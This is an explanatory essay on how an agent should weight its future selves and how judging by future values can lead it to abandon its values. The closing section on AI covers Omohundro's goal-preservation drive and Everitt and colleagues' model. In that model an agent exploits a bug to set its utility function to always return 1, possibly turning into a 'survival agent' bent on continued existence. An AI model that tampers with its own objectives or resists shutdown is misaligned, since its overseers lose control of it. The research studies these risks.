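# How an agent should weight its future selves, and how it could reduce itself to a bare utility maximiser

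## What does it mean to give weight to a future self?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among its options, given its beliefs and values. Most of the theory treats those values as fixed, but people's values change, often because of their choices. Someone who becomes a parent, emigrates or joins the police may come to care about things they didn't care about before. An agent that plans across such a change has to decide how much each later version of itself should count, and whose values to use in judging the life that version will lead. Philosophers have proposed numerical methods for deciding this. Some have the odd consequence that an agent able to alter its own values may do best, by its own calculation, to give up everything it now cares about in exchange for more utility.

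The question is old, but formal work on it is fairly recent. Strohmaier and Messerli observe in *Preference Change* that decision theory assumed static preferences for most of its history.

### Utility and expected utility

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes to represent how strongly an agent prefers them. The numbers need not stand for pleasure. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes the usual way to measure them, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. We give the outcomes the agent likes least and most any two numbers, say 0 and 100. For an outcome in between, we find the gamble on the best and worst outcomes that she likes exactly as much as having that outcome for sure. If the gamble offers a 70 per cent chance of the best outcome, the outcome in between has utility 70.

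Because the two starting numbers were a free choice, the zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. Doubling every utility and adding 1 gives a function that represents the same preferences, so a utility of 10 is neither large nor small on its own. Similarly, 10 and 20 degrees Celsius are 50 and 68 degrees Fahrenheit, so calling the second temperature "twice as hot" has no meaning. A change of scale preserves the order of the outcomes and the relative size of the gaps between them.

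Few acts have a certain outcome, so the theory ranks acts by expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. An act with an even chance of an outcome worth 10 or one worth 4 has an expected utility of 7. An expected utility maximiser is an agent that picks the act with the highest expected utility.

### Aneri's choice

Pettigrew's running example is Aneri, who has two job offers, one to train as a police officer and one to work as a conservation officer for her local council. She values conformity a little more than self-direction. Conservation work leaves some room for self-direction and would suit her as she is, while police work leaves very little and would frustrate her. But she knows that people tend to absorb the values of their workplace. If she joins the police, she will probably come to value conformity much more, and then the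 job will suit her well.

Call a person as she is at one time, with the values she has then, a self. Pettigrew gives Aneri's selves these utilities, all on one scale:

| Self | Life as a police officer | Life as a conservation officer |
|---|---|---|
| Aneri now | 3 | 5 |
| Aneri later, as a conservation officer | 3 | 5 |
| Aneri later, as a police officer | 10 | 1 |

If only Aneri's present values count, she should take the conservation job, which she values at 5, over the police job, which she values at 3. If each career is instead judged by the values she would have once in it, she should join the police, which would then score 10 to conservation's 5. Expected utility theory can't decide between these answers, because it starts from a single utility function and has no rule for choosing among several that belong to the same person.

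Neither simple rule fits every case. Pettigrew imagines Erik, who can pay his pension scheme an extra £50 now for a trip to a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety. He would love the trip today but will probably hate it then. His reactions at ninety should surely decide the matter. Fernando's pension scheme offers to donate a tenth of his pension to effective charities once he retires, and he cannot reverse the choice. He favours this now, but he expects that at retirement he will prefer to keep the money for his children. Pettigrew thinks Fernando should sign up, so in this case the present self's preference decides.

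Part of the difference is that Erik's values may not change at all. He wants physical enjoyment at both ages, and only the things that provide it change. Bricker (1980), in *Prudence*, distinguishes these cases by asking whether a desire is conditional on its own persistence. A diner may want dessert when he orders but be too full to want it later. He doesn't conflict with his later self, because he wanted dessert only on the assumption that he would still have an appetite for it. Fernando, however, wants his money to go to charity whatever he later comes to want, so he does conflict with his later self.

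### The weighted formula

Pettigrew's own proposal lets all of a person's selves count, each to some degree. In Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), a plain-language version of the argument, he likens a person to a corporate body: the current self makes decisions on behalf of the whole collective, then hands that power to the next self. The value of an act a is

V(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) × [ Σᵢ α(i, s) × U(i, s, a) ]

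Here s runs over the possible states of the world and i over the person's selves. P(s | a) is the probability of state s if she does a. U(i, s, a) is the utility that self i, in state s, assigns to the outcome of doing a, and α(i, s) is the weight of that self in that state. The formula takes the weighted sum of the selves' utilities within each state, then averages these sums across states by probability. A state must specify what the agent will value at each time as well as the external facts, since her choice affects her values too. She uses only her present beliefs for the probabilities, which already reflect whatever she knows about what her other selves believed or will learn.

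Other schemes differ from this one in which weights they allow. Pettigrew's weights lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1 in each state.

Suppose Aneri ignores her past selves and gives her present self weight α, which leaves 1 − α for her future self. The conservation job is worth 5 whatever the weights, because her present self and her future self in that job both score it at 5. The police job is worth 3α + 10(1 − α), which is more than 5 when her future self's weight is above 2/7. In a second version, Pettigrew replaces the utilities 3, 5 and 10 with 2, 6 and 18, and the police job is then worth more when the future self's weight is above 1/4.

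These thresholds are low because Pettigrew builds a large jump in utility into the figures. As he first tells the story, police work would fit Aneri's later values only very slightly better than conservation work fits her present ones. If we replace the 10 with 5.5 to reflect that, she should join the police only if her future self's weight is above 4/5.

The calculation never uses two entries in the table, the 1 that the police officer would assign to a life in conservation and the 3 that the later conservation officer would assign to a life in the police. Each self scores only the world it belongs to, so the formula compares the police officer's opinion of police work with the conservation officer's opinion of conservation work, and the result depends heavily on each self's scale. If the police officer's numbers were 20 and 2 instead of 10 and 1, they would represent her preferences just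 as well, but the future weight needed to tip the decision would fall from 2/7 to 2/17. The formula therefore makes sense only if there is some non-arbitrary way to match the zero and unit of one self's scale with those of another's. Bricker's theory needs the same assumption, which he openly takes for granted.

Pettigrew distinguishes local utilities, which record what a self values at its own time, from decision-making utilities, which are weighted sums of the local ones and which the present self acts on. Aneri's local utility for police work today is 3, but if she gives her present and future selves equal weight, her decision-making utility for it is 6.5. She can therefore rationally take a job that she does not much want at present.

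Some will object that Aneri has only one set of utilities to consider. If she cares about what her future self will want, that concern is one of the things she values now, and her current utility function should already include it. Pettigrew, who credits the objection to the philosopher Sarah Moss, concedes that it succeeds for anyone who thinks utilities merely summarise a person's preferences among acts. He instead takes them to measure the strength of a desire, a real psychological quantity that shows in how disappointed people are when they miss something and how much they will risk to get it. On that view, Aneri can notice how little police work appeals to her now, notice separately how much it will appeal to her later, and still have to decide what to do about the difference. That seems a fair description of how people deliberate about such choices, but it relies on many psychological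 assumptions that many economists would rather avoid.

Pettigrew thinks rationality sets few limits on what the weights should be. Many philosophers agree with David Hume that reason cannot criticise a person's basic desires, and Pettigrew thinks much the same about how a person combines the desires of her selves. The limits he does accept are closer to moral ones, such as an obligation to past selves who made sacrifices.

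### Two questions behind every scheme

Any scheme for weighting future selves has to specify how much each self counts and whose values are used to judge that self's life. The weights specify the first and the utility function specifies the second, but the two are easy to confuse. Someone who says "I care about my future self" may mean that she wants that self to get what it will want, or that she wants its life to go well by her present values, as a parent may want a teenager's life to go well without sharing the teenager's idea of what that involves.

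An agent can judge a future life by present values, scoring it with the utility function she has now, or by future values, scoring it with the utility function of the self who will live it. If she puts her present function in every slot of the formula, and that function scores whole histories of the world, the weights make no difference. They sum to 1 and the score is the same for every self, so the formula reduces to ordinary expected utility. Under present values, the weights matter only when each score covers just one self's stretch of life. The agent can then care less about how things go at ninety than at forty while applying today's standards to both.

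When we give weight to a future self's values, it also matters whether each self scores only its own stretch of time or the whole history. Pettigrew's Chinara longs to have written a novel, but expects to stop caring about it once it is finished. If each self scores only its own stretch, the novel is worth nothing to any of them, because she no longer wants it by the time she has it. If each self scores the whole history, the novel has value for the earlier selves who wanted it written.

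In Bricker's example, the right choice depends on whose values are used to judge it. A would-be philosopher can either take his only offer, a teaching post in rural Wyoming, or drive a taxi in New York. He dislikes the countryside and would still dislike it as a cab driver, but if he moved, he would soon come to love it and be far more satisfied than he would be in New York. By the cab driver's preferences, staying is right. Bricker instead favours scoring each possible life by the preferences the man would have while living it, which means the philosopher should move.

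Bricker's argument relies on an imaginary pill that turns whoever takes it into a miserable slave who prefers whatever actually happens to anything that might have happened. By the slave's own preferences, he has picked the best life open to him, though still a bad one. Bricker concludes that we should not judge all the alternatives by any one man's preferences. The example counts against using the preferences an agent will end up with as a fixed standard. It is a much weaker objection to using the preferences he has before he chooses, since those would presumably lead him to refuse the pill.

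### Relation R

Parfit (1984) argues in *Reasons and Persons* that what matters in survival is a psychological relation, which he calls relation R. This is the best-known challenge to the view that identity settles how much a future self counts. On that view, the police officer's interests should count in full for Aneri because the officer will be Aneri. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005) explains that relation R has two parts. Psychological connectedness consists of direct links between two selves: memories, intentions that the later self carries out, lasting beliefs and desires, and similarity of character. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. A man of eighty who remembers nothing of being ten can still be continuous with the boy, because he remembers being forty and at forty he remembered being ten.

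Parfit's main case is fission, the splitting of one self into several later selves that exist at the same time. Suppose that each half of a man's brain can sustain his whole psychology, and that a surgeon transplants the halves into the bodies of his two brothers. Both people who wake up have his memories, plans and character. He cannot be identical to both, because they are two people, and there is no reason to think he is one rather than the other. So he appears not to survive. Yet he is connected to each of them as fully as he would ordinarily be to himself tomorrow, and it would be strange to think the operation as bad as death. Parfit concludes that identity is not what matters in survival.

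The philosopher David Lewis resisted this step. On his account, which Parfit discusses, two people existed all along and shared their earlier stages, so identity and relation R can still coincide.

Connectedness is the part of relation R that matters most for weighting future selves, because it comes in degrees. People usually understand identity as all or nothing, so the pensioner either will be Fernando or will not. On that view, "It will be me" is equally true of tomorrow's self and of a self fifty years away that shares few of one's memories and none of one's aims. If concern should follow relation R, those two selves may deserve different weights. Bricker suspects that identity itself may be a matter of degree, which would lead to much the same difficulty.

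### Bare utility maximisers

An expected utility maximiser may value anything. Fernando can be one while wanting money to reach effective charities, and his utility function only records how much he wants this. A bare utility maximiser is an agent that has given up its other values to get more utility, which is now its only aim. Using the weighted formula does not by itself turn an expected utility maximiser into a bare one. Aneri ends up valuing either conservation work or conformity, which are both things in the world rather than utility itself. But once an agent judges by future values, it can raise the total in two ways. It can give a future self more of what that self wants, or it can change what that self wants so that the same life receives a higher score.

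## How could maximising utility lead an agent to give up its other values?

Four premises, each of which many people would accept on its own, can lead an agent to become a bare utility maximiser:

1. Maximisation: the agent picks the option that gives its future selves the most utility.
2. Future values: the utility of a future self's life is the score which that self will give it.
3. Control: the agent's options include changing what its future selves value.
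4. A higher score: some values the agent could adopt would produce more utility than its present ones.

The agent should then adopt whichever values produce the most utility. An ordinary maximiser with the utility function U₀ picks the act a that maximises U₀(a). An agent that also controls its later utility function picks an act a and a function U together to maximise U(a). Its present function U₀ no longer appears in the calculation, so the agent will keep it only if no other available function gives a higher number.

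Replies to this argument reject different premises. Someone who judges future lives by present values rejects the premise about future values, as does someone who refuses to count any desire that the choice itself would create. Setting a fixed limit on what an agent will trade away means it no longer simply maximises. If the selves before and after a change share no common scale, no new values can produce a higher score, because the two scores can't be compared. Others accept the framework but argue that people have desires that are easy to overlook, such as a desire not to be tampered with, which make the total after the change lower than it looks.

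The argument assumes that agents can control their desires, but Dorsey (2018), in *Preferences and Prudential Reasons*, grants that changing one's preferences is usually hard and may not work. Though that is a good practical reason to be wary, it doesn't settle what someone should do if a pill is certain to work. Formal models of self-modifying artificial agents also assume this kind of control.

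### A pill that raises the score

Suppose an agent expects a life that scores 60 by its present values. If those values don't change, its later self will also score that life 60. But the agent could take a pill that leaves its later self with a single, easily met desire, such as carrying a certain pebble in its pocket. That self would score its life 100. By the agent's present values, the same life scores only 5, because it would be safe and painless but contain almost nothing else the agent cares about. A stronger pill would make the desire for the pebble ten times as strong, and the later self would score its life 1,000.

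| Option | Score by present values | Score by the later self's values |
|---|---|---|
| No pill | 60 | 60 |
| Pill | 5 | 100 |
| Stronger pill | 5 | 1,000 |

If the agent counts only its later self and judges by future values, it will take the pill, and it will choose the stronger one if it can. If it judges by present values, it will refuse both pills, because it compares 60 with 5 however much utility it would get by its future values.

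The two pills lead to the same outward life, with the same pebble in the same pocket. The extra 900 units come entirely from the stronger desire. The difference makes sense only if utilities measure something real on a single scale, as Pettigrew assumes. If each self's unit is arbitrary, the two pills might produce the same preferences, described with different numbers.

### Easier, stronger and more numerous desires

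Most of the debate about such pills concerns the desire-satisfaction theory of well-being. As Yu (2022) explains in *Hidden Desires*, this theory holds that satisfied desires make a person's life go better and frustrated desires make it go worse, with stronger desires counting for more. The simplest version adds up the strengths of the satisfied desires and subtracts those of the frustrated ones. If an agent has ten desires of strength 10 and eight are satisfied, its score is 80 − 20 = 60.

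The agent can raise that score in several ways without improving anything in the world. It can swap the two frustrated desires for two that are easier to satisfy, which brings the score to 100. It can strengthen the desires it is sure to satisfy. Or it can add new ones, however trivial. Another 94 satisfied desires of strength 10 would bring the original 60 up to 1,000. An agent that counted only the proportion of its desires that it satisfied would gain nothing from strengthening or adding desires once all of them were satisfied. But it would still gain by swapping hard desires for easy ones, since an agent like the pebble-carrier satisfies 100 per cent of its desires.

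In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines someone offering to inject you with a drug that will make you wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The injections are neither pleasant nor painful, and you will never run out. If we measure your life by the sum of your satisfied desires, the addiction makes it go better, because satisfying a strong desire every day soon outweighs your dislike of being an addict. Parfit thinks this counts against adding up desires in that way.

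Zinke's *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* describes a "preference adjustment machine" that combines all these methods. The machine first deletes the user's unsatisfied preferences, then gives her preferences of maximal strength for whatever is the case. For example, if the number of fish in the Amazon is even, she will desperately want it to be even. Total preference satisfaction would rise further if the machine also created new subjects with preferences, which resembles an agent gaining utility by multiplying its selves.

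An agent that counts utility as pleasure has yet another option, since it can produce the pleasure directly and need not change any desires.

### Why judge a life by the values of the person living it?

Although the machine looks absurd to most people, the main reason to judge a life by a person's future values is that she has to live the life she chooses, and she will do so with the values she has then. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, holds that how good a life is for you depends on how you feel about it while you are leading it, not on how you would have felt about it if you had never led it. McKerlie (2007), commenting on a paper of Bykvist's, agrees with the broad idea that when a choice will create one of two future selves with conflicting preferences, the prudent option is to create the one that will have the higher well-being, which in the pill example is the pebble-carrier.

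Bricker says that a prudent person tries to get what he wants and, whenever possible, makes himself want what he gets. But he takes no position on whether it is rational to be prudent.

The other reason is that judging by present values can seem too conservative. Forrester (2024), in *The Desire Machine*, points out that if you stop wanting something, you stop trying to bring it about, so losing a desire will usually seem bad when judged by that desire. If we always judged this way, we would have to conclude that it was a huge mistake to give up our childhood desires. This seems too quick, since many childhood desires, like the diner's desire for dessert, are conditional on their own persistence, and a child loses nothing by outgrowing them. But the problem remains for unconditional desires, like Fernando's wish that his pension go to charity.

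Forrester then shows how judging by later desires leads by small steps to something like Zinke's machine. Suppose someone can acquire either a desire to go to Mars or a desire to take up woodworking. Whichever she acquires, she will prefer the life in which she has it, so her later desires don't settle the choice. It seems sensible to break the tie in favour of woodworking, because she can do it. But if easily satisfied desires are better, then desires that the world has already satisfied are best, and she should want everything to be exactly as it is. Forrester's "desire machine" produces this state through minor neurosurgery. Its users approve of everything that happens, so they lose any motivation to act and become lethargic.

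### Are attachments replaceable?

In "Desire Formation and Human Good" (2006), the philosopher Richard Arneson imagines that he is married to Sam, committed to his family and friends, and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. Someone offers him a pill that would remove these desires immediately and without hardship. He would then want only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television, and he would satisfy more desire over his lifetime. Arneson argues that if a good life consists in satisfying desires, we should form whichever desires are easiest to satisfy.

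John Rawls made a similar objection in 1982, in a passage that Zinke quotes. If overall satisfaction is all that matters, he wrote, people must be ready "even to abandon attachments and loyalties" whenever doing so promises more satisfaction overall. Rawls called people with this attitude "bare persons".

The objection is that a utility maximiser's attachments become replaceable. Arneson's love for Sam contributes some amount to his total, and anything else that contributed as much would do equally well. Population ethics has the same problem, since a theory that simply adds up well-being can favour killing a happy person and replacing him with a happier one. Arneson's pill makes a similar replacement within a single life, swapping one set of desires for another.

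Replacement isn't always objectionable. People change careers and fall in love more than once, and we encourage children to develop new interests, often without knowing which old ones they will keep. But Arneson's pill is objectionable because he cares about Sam for Sam's sake, not as one of several possible means to a satisfied desire.

The difference between two versions of the theory is central to the argument. On the first, what is good for Arneson is the thing he wants, his life with Sam. On the second, what is good for him is the combination of wanting something and getting it. Yu notes that Dorsey draws this distinction and thinks that only the first version can explain what is wrong with such pills. On the second version, any well-satisfied desire will do. An agent that adopts it has already started to treat satisfaction itself as the aim and its particular values as ways to get it.

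### Faith and the astronaut pill

Dorsey's own example is Faith, a respected Air Force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut. If she takes the last set of tests, she will become one. She could instead take a pill that permanently changes her desires so that she prefers to remain a pilot on Earth. We can assume, as Yu does, that the new desire would be exactly as strong as the old one. Faith would then be equally well off either way, and the desire-satisfaction theory seems to imply that she should be indifferent. Dorsey thinks she clearly ought to become an astronaut.

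Counting only idealised preferences, the ones Faith would have if she were fully informed and rational, wouldn't help, because Dorsey points out that the pill could change those too. He instead denies that her reasons depend on her total welfare. On his view, each person has a list of things that would benefit her, ranked by how much, and her reasons of self-interest are reasons to obtain the things on it. Being an astronaut is on Faith's list. Taking the pill would only add something new to the list, and Dorsey thinks self-interest gives her no reason for or against doing that. If she took the pill, her mistake would be failing to become an astronaut.

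By the same reasoning, the agent in the pill example has no self-interested reason to take either pill. But Yu argues that people sometimes have reason to change their lists. Someone who wants to be a violinist but has no musical talent, and who would be happy and successful as an engineer, has some reason to start wanting to be an engineer. A man who badly wants to be taller but can't be has a reason to become content with his height. In both cases changing would make the person much better off, and it's hard to see what else a reason of self-interest could depend on.

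Dorsey allows that total welfare might provide a reason, perhaps a very weak one, which could explain why it makes sense to drop an unachievable whim. That would help with Yu's cases but weaken the protection against the pill. If even a weak reason grows in proportion to the welfare at stake, a pill that gives enough welfare will provide a strong reason to take it.

Heathwood (2024), in *From the Perspective of Prudence, Is It Just as Reasonable to Change...*, starts from the view that changing your desires to fit the world is just as good for you as changing the world to fit your desires. Heathwood is responding to a later version of Dorsey's theory, from *A Theory of Prudence* (2021). Dorsey now counts past and future desires as well as present ones, but excludes any reason that would exist only because the agent performed the act. Faith's future desire to be a pilot therefore can't justify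 taking the pill that would create it.

Heathwood first considers a version of the case without the pill, in which Faith would come to prefer being a pilot if she thought about the decision a little longer. Her options have the same structure as before, so Dorsey seems to have to say that she should stop thinking and apply to be an astronaut. Most people would find that odd. Perhaps we dislike the option of taking the pill in the original case only because we dislike mind-altering pills.

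A second case also leaves out Faith's long history of wanting to be an astronaut and the impression that astronauts achieve more than pilots. Riesen has to paint his house white or grey. He currently prefers white, but with more thought he would prefer grey, and he will be permanently happy with whichever he picks. Heathwood thinks it makes no difference what Riesen does. That is surely right, but it may be because Riesen cares so little. Dorsey had already suggested that if someone doesn't mind whether he satisfies a preference or loses it, the preference may not express his values. The example shows that some preferences are replaceable, but not that Faith's ambition or Arneson's marriage is.

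Heathwood's final case is harder for Dorsey. Steven lives in Fargo, North Dakota, and will spend the rest of his life there. He is severely depressed and has no preferences about the weather, present or future. Drug C would cure him and make him prefer cold weather, while Drug W would cure him and make him prefer warm weather. He should obviously take Drug C. But the only reason to choose it is that he will then enjoy living in a cold place, and he will prefer cold weather only if he takes the drug. Any theory that ignores created desires gets this case wrong. A less strict theory could count them only when the agent's existing values don't decide between the options, which would favour Drug C without favouring the pebble pill.

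Heathwood concludes that Faith has just as much reason to take the pill as to become an astronaut. He also identifies a way to resist this conclusion without separating self-interest from well-being. Henry Sidgwick described a view on which a person's future good is whatever they would now want if they foresaw all the consequences of their options. By that standard, becoming an astronaut is better for Faith as well as more prudent. This amounts to judging her futures by her present values, improved by full information.

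### Hidden desires

Yu defends the desire-satisfaction theory without changing it. Readers assume that Faith is a normal person, and normal people have desires that the description of her case leaves out. They want to keep the desires central to who they are. They don't want their minds changed by artificial means, which is why they might prefer talking therapy to an equally effective drug with no side effects. And they want their lives to be meaningful, which is less likely if they give up a lifelong goal at the last minute for no reason. Taking the pill would frustrate any of these desires that Faith has.

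Yu gives Faith's wish to be an astronaut a strength of 5 and her wish to keep that ambition a strength of 3. If she becomes an astronaut she scores 5 + 3 = 8, and if she takes the pill she scores 5 − 3 = 2. The pill could also give her a new desire, of strength 3, to have lost her ambition, which would raise the pill's score to 5, still less than 8. But if the new desire has a strength of 6, both options score 8, and Yu accepts that self-interest then gives her no reason to choose one over the other. He adds that she might still have other reasons to become an astronaut, such as self-respect.

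The defence therefore raises the utility that a change of values must offer, but doesn't rule the change out. Suppose that the scores of 60 and 100 left out a desire, of strength 25, to keep the agent's present values. Including it adds 25 to the unchanged life and subtracts 25 from the pill, so the scores become 85 and 75 and the agent should refuse the pill. The stronger pill would still score 975. We can also stipulate that the original scores already included every desire, in which case this one can't be added again.

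Zinke gives another reason to doubt that desires about desires can block the argument. If someone wants nobody to change her preference for the mountains, the machine can remove that higher-order desire first and the preference afterwards. A desire that refers to itself, such as a desire that nobody interfere with this very desire, is harder to remove, since removing it goes against it. But it is only one desire, and enough new satisfied desires will outweigh it.

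### Coherent and fitting desires

Forrester considers whether rationality might limit how far our desires can change. Perhaps we should change them only in ways that make them more coherent, for example by dropping a desire for something we know is impossible. Most of the desires that the desire machine creates would not coherently extend what its users wanted before, but an adult's desires don't coherently extend a five-year-old's either. The coherence requirement also doesn't lower the later life's high score, so it shares a problem with Dorsey's view. Both imply that you shouldn't enter the machine even though you would be better off in it.

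Forrester prefers to say that desires, like fears, can be more or less fitting. It is fitting to fear something that could harm you and to desire something good. On this view, a satisfied desire adds to your well-being in proportion to how fitting it is. People in the desire machine want every injustice that occurs, but these desires are unfitting, so satisfying them does those people little or no good.

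This proposal gives up part of what attracted people to desire theories, because the later self's values alone no longer determine the score. It may also need to be stricter than Forrester makes it. Suppose a desire to carry a pebble counts for a twentieth of its strength, while the desires in the unchanged life count in full. The pill then scores 5 and the stronger pill 50, both below the unchanged life's 60, but a pill twice as strong as the stronger one would score 100. Forrester leaves open whether any desire is completely unfitting. Unless some desires count for nothing, or strength has a limit, a strong enough desire for something trivial will still outscore the unchanged life.

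### Pleasure and the experience machine

On a hedonistic view, pleasure is the only thing that makes a life good, so a pill that produced enough pleasure would be worth taking whatever else you lost. Robert Nozick's experience machine (1974) is the standard objection. The machine would simulate any experience you wanted, and you could spend your life in it believing you were writing a great novel or making friends. Most people think plugging in would not be good for them, even if it were more pleasant than their real lives.

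Desire theorists can easily explain what is wrong with plugging into Nozick's machine, since most people want to write the novel, not just believe that they have. Forrester's machine poses the equivalent problem for desire theorists, because it changes your desires to match the world instead of simulating a world that matches your desires. An agent that judges by its future values could use both machines, first making itself want only simulated experiences and then plugging into Nozick's.

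Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, argues against valuing only happiness in *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007). The futurist Greg Stock had told him that pills would soon replace the joy of scientific discovery and that real discovery couldn't compete. Yudkowsky replied that this was possible, so he would make sure never to take them. He values a discovery only if someone enjoys it, but he also wants the discovery to be real. Happiness may result from almost everything we do without being our only reason for doing it, just as someone who takes ibuprofen while writing doesn't write to get rid of a headache.

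An agent with many values can still give them up if it judges each future by the values it would have in that future. Someone who cares about art, science, love and freedom would take the pebble pill on that basis. Yudkowsky avoids this because he judges by the values he has now. He says he wouldn't enter a convincing simulation even if he could take a pill to forget that it wasn't real. An agent that already valued only pleasure could also judge by its present values, and it would take Stock's pills without having to change those values.

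### The case for accepting the conclusion

The best argument for taking the pill is that refusing it seems to benefit nobody. The later self would be entirely satisfied and would not regret the change. An agent that refuses gets a life that scores 60 instead of one that would score 100 for the person living it. Heathwood thinks it close to a truism that we have most self-interested reason to do whatever is most in our interest. If the pill makes someone's life go better, it would take a strong argument to show that prudence forbids taking it.

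Zinke argues that an opponent who gives the agent's actual desires priority over those it might acquire must justify that priority. She accepts that it is sometimes right to change people's preferences, as when a teenager with a terrible voice longs to be a pop star and her parents encourage her to take up painting. But she finds it counterintuitive that everyone should enter the adjustment machine. The obvious compromise is to satisfy people's actual preferences where possible and change them only where it isn't. However, the natural reasons for that rule appeal to autonomy or to a person's identity, which can't have independent value for someone who thinks that only satisfied preferences matter.

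The argument is even stronger if we reverse the choice. If the agent had started life wanting only its pebble, then judging by its present values, it should refuse an antidote that would give it friends and a career. Most people acquired their values through upbringing and accident, much as Aneri would absorb hers from the police. It can seem arbitrary to let those values rule out a change just because the person had them first.

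Still, an agent has to evaluate its options from some point of view. Judging them by whichever utility function produces the largest number is one such point of view, and Arneson, who loves Sam, has no obvious reason to adopt it. Heathwood's conclusion is also only about self-interest, so someone could agree that the pill would be better for him and still refuse it for Sam's sake.

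## Would a rational agent rewrite its own utility function?

An agent deciding whether to take the pebble pill still has its old values. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argues that this leads almost all sufficiently capable artificial agents to protect their utility functions. An agent's later actions will serve whatever utility function it has then, and if that function has changed, they will probably do less for what the agent cares about now. Keeping its goals therefore helps an agent achieve them, whatever they are, so it needs no separate desire to stay the same.

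In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro gives the example of an agent that loves books. If an arsonist talked it into wanting to burn them, it would work against its original goal. Milder changes also interfere with the original goal. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro describes a robot that values winning at chess and would resist an attempt to make it value checkers too, because it would then play less chess. A robot with both interests might satisfy more desires overall, but this robot judges the change by its present utility function, which includes only chess.

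Omohundro allows exceptions when changing the utility function serves the agent's present goals. A very poor agent might accept payment to start caring about a marketer's products. A defeated military system might accept new goals that keep some of its original ones, because the alternative is destruction. An agent could also give itself a desire to retaliate against anyone who harms it, even if retaliating hurts it too, and reveal this desire to deter attackers. By the same reasoning, an agent that judges by present values would take the pebble pill if someone credibly threatened to destroy everything it cares about unless it did, but it wouldn't take the pill just to get more utility.

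### Three ways to value a change

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalises Omohundro's argument and shows that it holds only for agents that calculate value in a particular way.

In their model, an agent acts in steps. Its action at step t consists of something it does in the world and a choice of the utility function uₜ₊₁ that it will have at the next step. It leaves itself unchanged by choosing uₜ₊₁ = uₜ. A utility function gives each step a score between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. The agent's policy is its rule for what to do after any possible history. The model lets the agent adopt any utility function at any time, which exaggerates what a real agent could do but covers the worst case.

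Write hₜ for the history up to and including step t, and E for an expected value. The three value functions are:

- Hedonistic: V = E[ uₜ₊₁(hₜ) + γuₜ₊₂(hₜ₊₁) + γ²uₜ₊₃(hₜ₊₂) + … ], assuming the present policy chooses all later actions
- Ignorant: V = E[ uₜ(hₜ) + γuₜ(hₜ₊₁) + γ²uₜ(hₜ₊₂) + … ], assuming the present policy chooses all later actions
- Realistic: V = E[ uₜ(hₜ) + γuₜ(hₜ₊₁) + γ²uₜ(hₜ₊₂) + … ], assuming the policy the agent will actually have at each step chooses the action at that step

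A hedonistic agent judges future outcomes by the utility function it will have at the time. Everitt and colleagues prove that adopting a utility function that assigns 1 to everything is an optimal choice for such an agent. Its total is then 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible, whatever happens in the world. This also holds if the agent correctly predicts its later policies.

Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. It finds a bug that lets it type a command to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. A hedonistic agent will use the command, and then it has no reason to play well. In the worst case, it becomes what they call a survival agent, which cares only about continuing to exist so that it keeps receiving its perfect score. It might instead become indifferent to being shut down.

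A hedonistic agent is in effect a bare utility maximiser from the start, because even if its utility function is about chess, it will exchange that function for any other that gives a higher number. As with the stronger pill, the agent may gain nothing but a higher number, since a function that assigns 1 to everything represents the same preferences as one that assigns 0 to everything.

An ignorant agent judges outcomes by its present utility function but does not foresee that modifying itself will change how it acts. Because it expects to keep its present policy, it assigns the same value to an action whether or not a self-modification comes with it, and so it may damage itself by accident. Designers are likely to build such an agent if they assume that its actions can affect only the outside world.

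A realistic agent also judges by its present utility function, but it predicts correctly how its later selves will act. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts out choosing optimally, every policy it later adopts will also choose optimally by its original utility function. It wouldn't switch to a policy that does worse by that function in some situation that might arise, because keeping its original policy would have a higher expected value. It may still rewrite itself in harmless ways, for example to compute faster. The theorem covers only situations the agent might reach, so a later policy may be bad in others.

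In the pill example, the three agents would calculate as follows, assuming that a pill affects the agent's outward life only by changing what it later chooses to do:

| Agent | No pill | Pill | Stronger pill | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 60 | 100 | 1,000 | Takes the stronger pill |
| Ignorant | 60 | 60 | 60 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 60 | 5 | 5 | Refuses both pills |

The ignorant agent scores each pill at 60 because it expects to keep seeing its friends and doing its work after taking it. If it takes one, it will spend its time on the pebble, and its life will be worth 5 by the values it used to make the choice.

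Everitt and colleagues conclude that the option to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent's value function accounts for the effects of self-modification and uses the agent's current utility function to evaluate the future. Both conditions are necessary, since the ignorant agent fails the first and the hedonistic agent fails the second.

"Harmless" here means harmless as judged by the agent's original utility function, which Everitt and colleagues use to measure its performance. They acknowledge that it is nearly a tautology that realistic agents perform well by this measure. Their theorem is useful to a designer who wants an agent to keep the goals it was built with. But because anyone who judges by future values will reject the measure, the theorem can't settle the dispute with Heathwood, who thinks the pill makes a person's life go better.

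The theorem shows that an agent can refuse the pill without a desire to stay the same. Yu had to give Faith such a desire, and a large enough gain in utility could outweigh it. The realistic agent's utility function neither rewards nor punishes self-modification, yet the agent refuses even the stronger pill.

### Does rationality require an agent to keep its goals?

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. The usual argument for such a requirement is that an agent fails to take a necessary means to achieving its goals if it changes them. They reply that once an agent abandons a goal, it no longer has that goal, so it isn't failing to take the means to any goal it has.

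The realistic agent seems to escape this objection, because when it chooses the change at step t, it still has the old goal and uses uₜ to score everything that follows. By that standard, the change is a bad option. The objection is stronger against a thinner idea of rationality, which requires an agent to pursue its goals at each moment but not to make sure it will still pursue them later. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow uses standard decision theory to argue that rationality biases an agent towards preserving its basic desires, even if we pick those desires at random. This gives Omohundro some support, though a bias is weaker than a requirement and leaves room for his exceptions.

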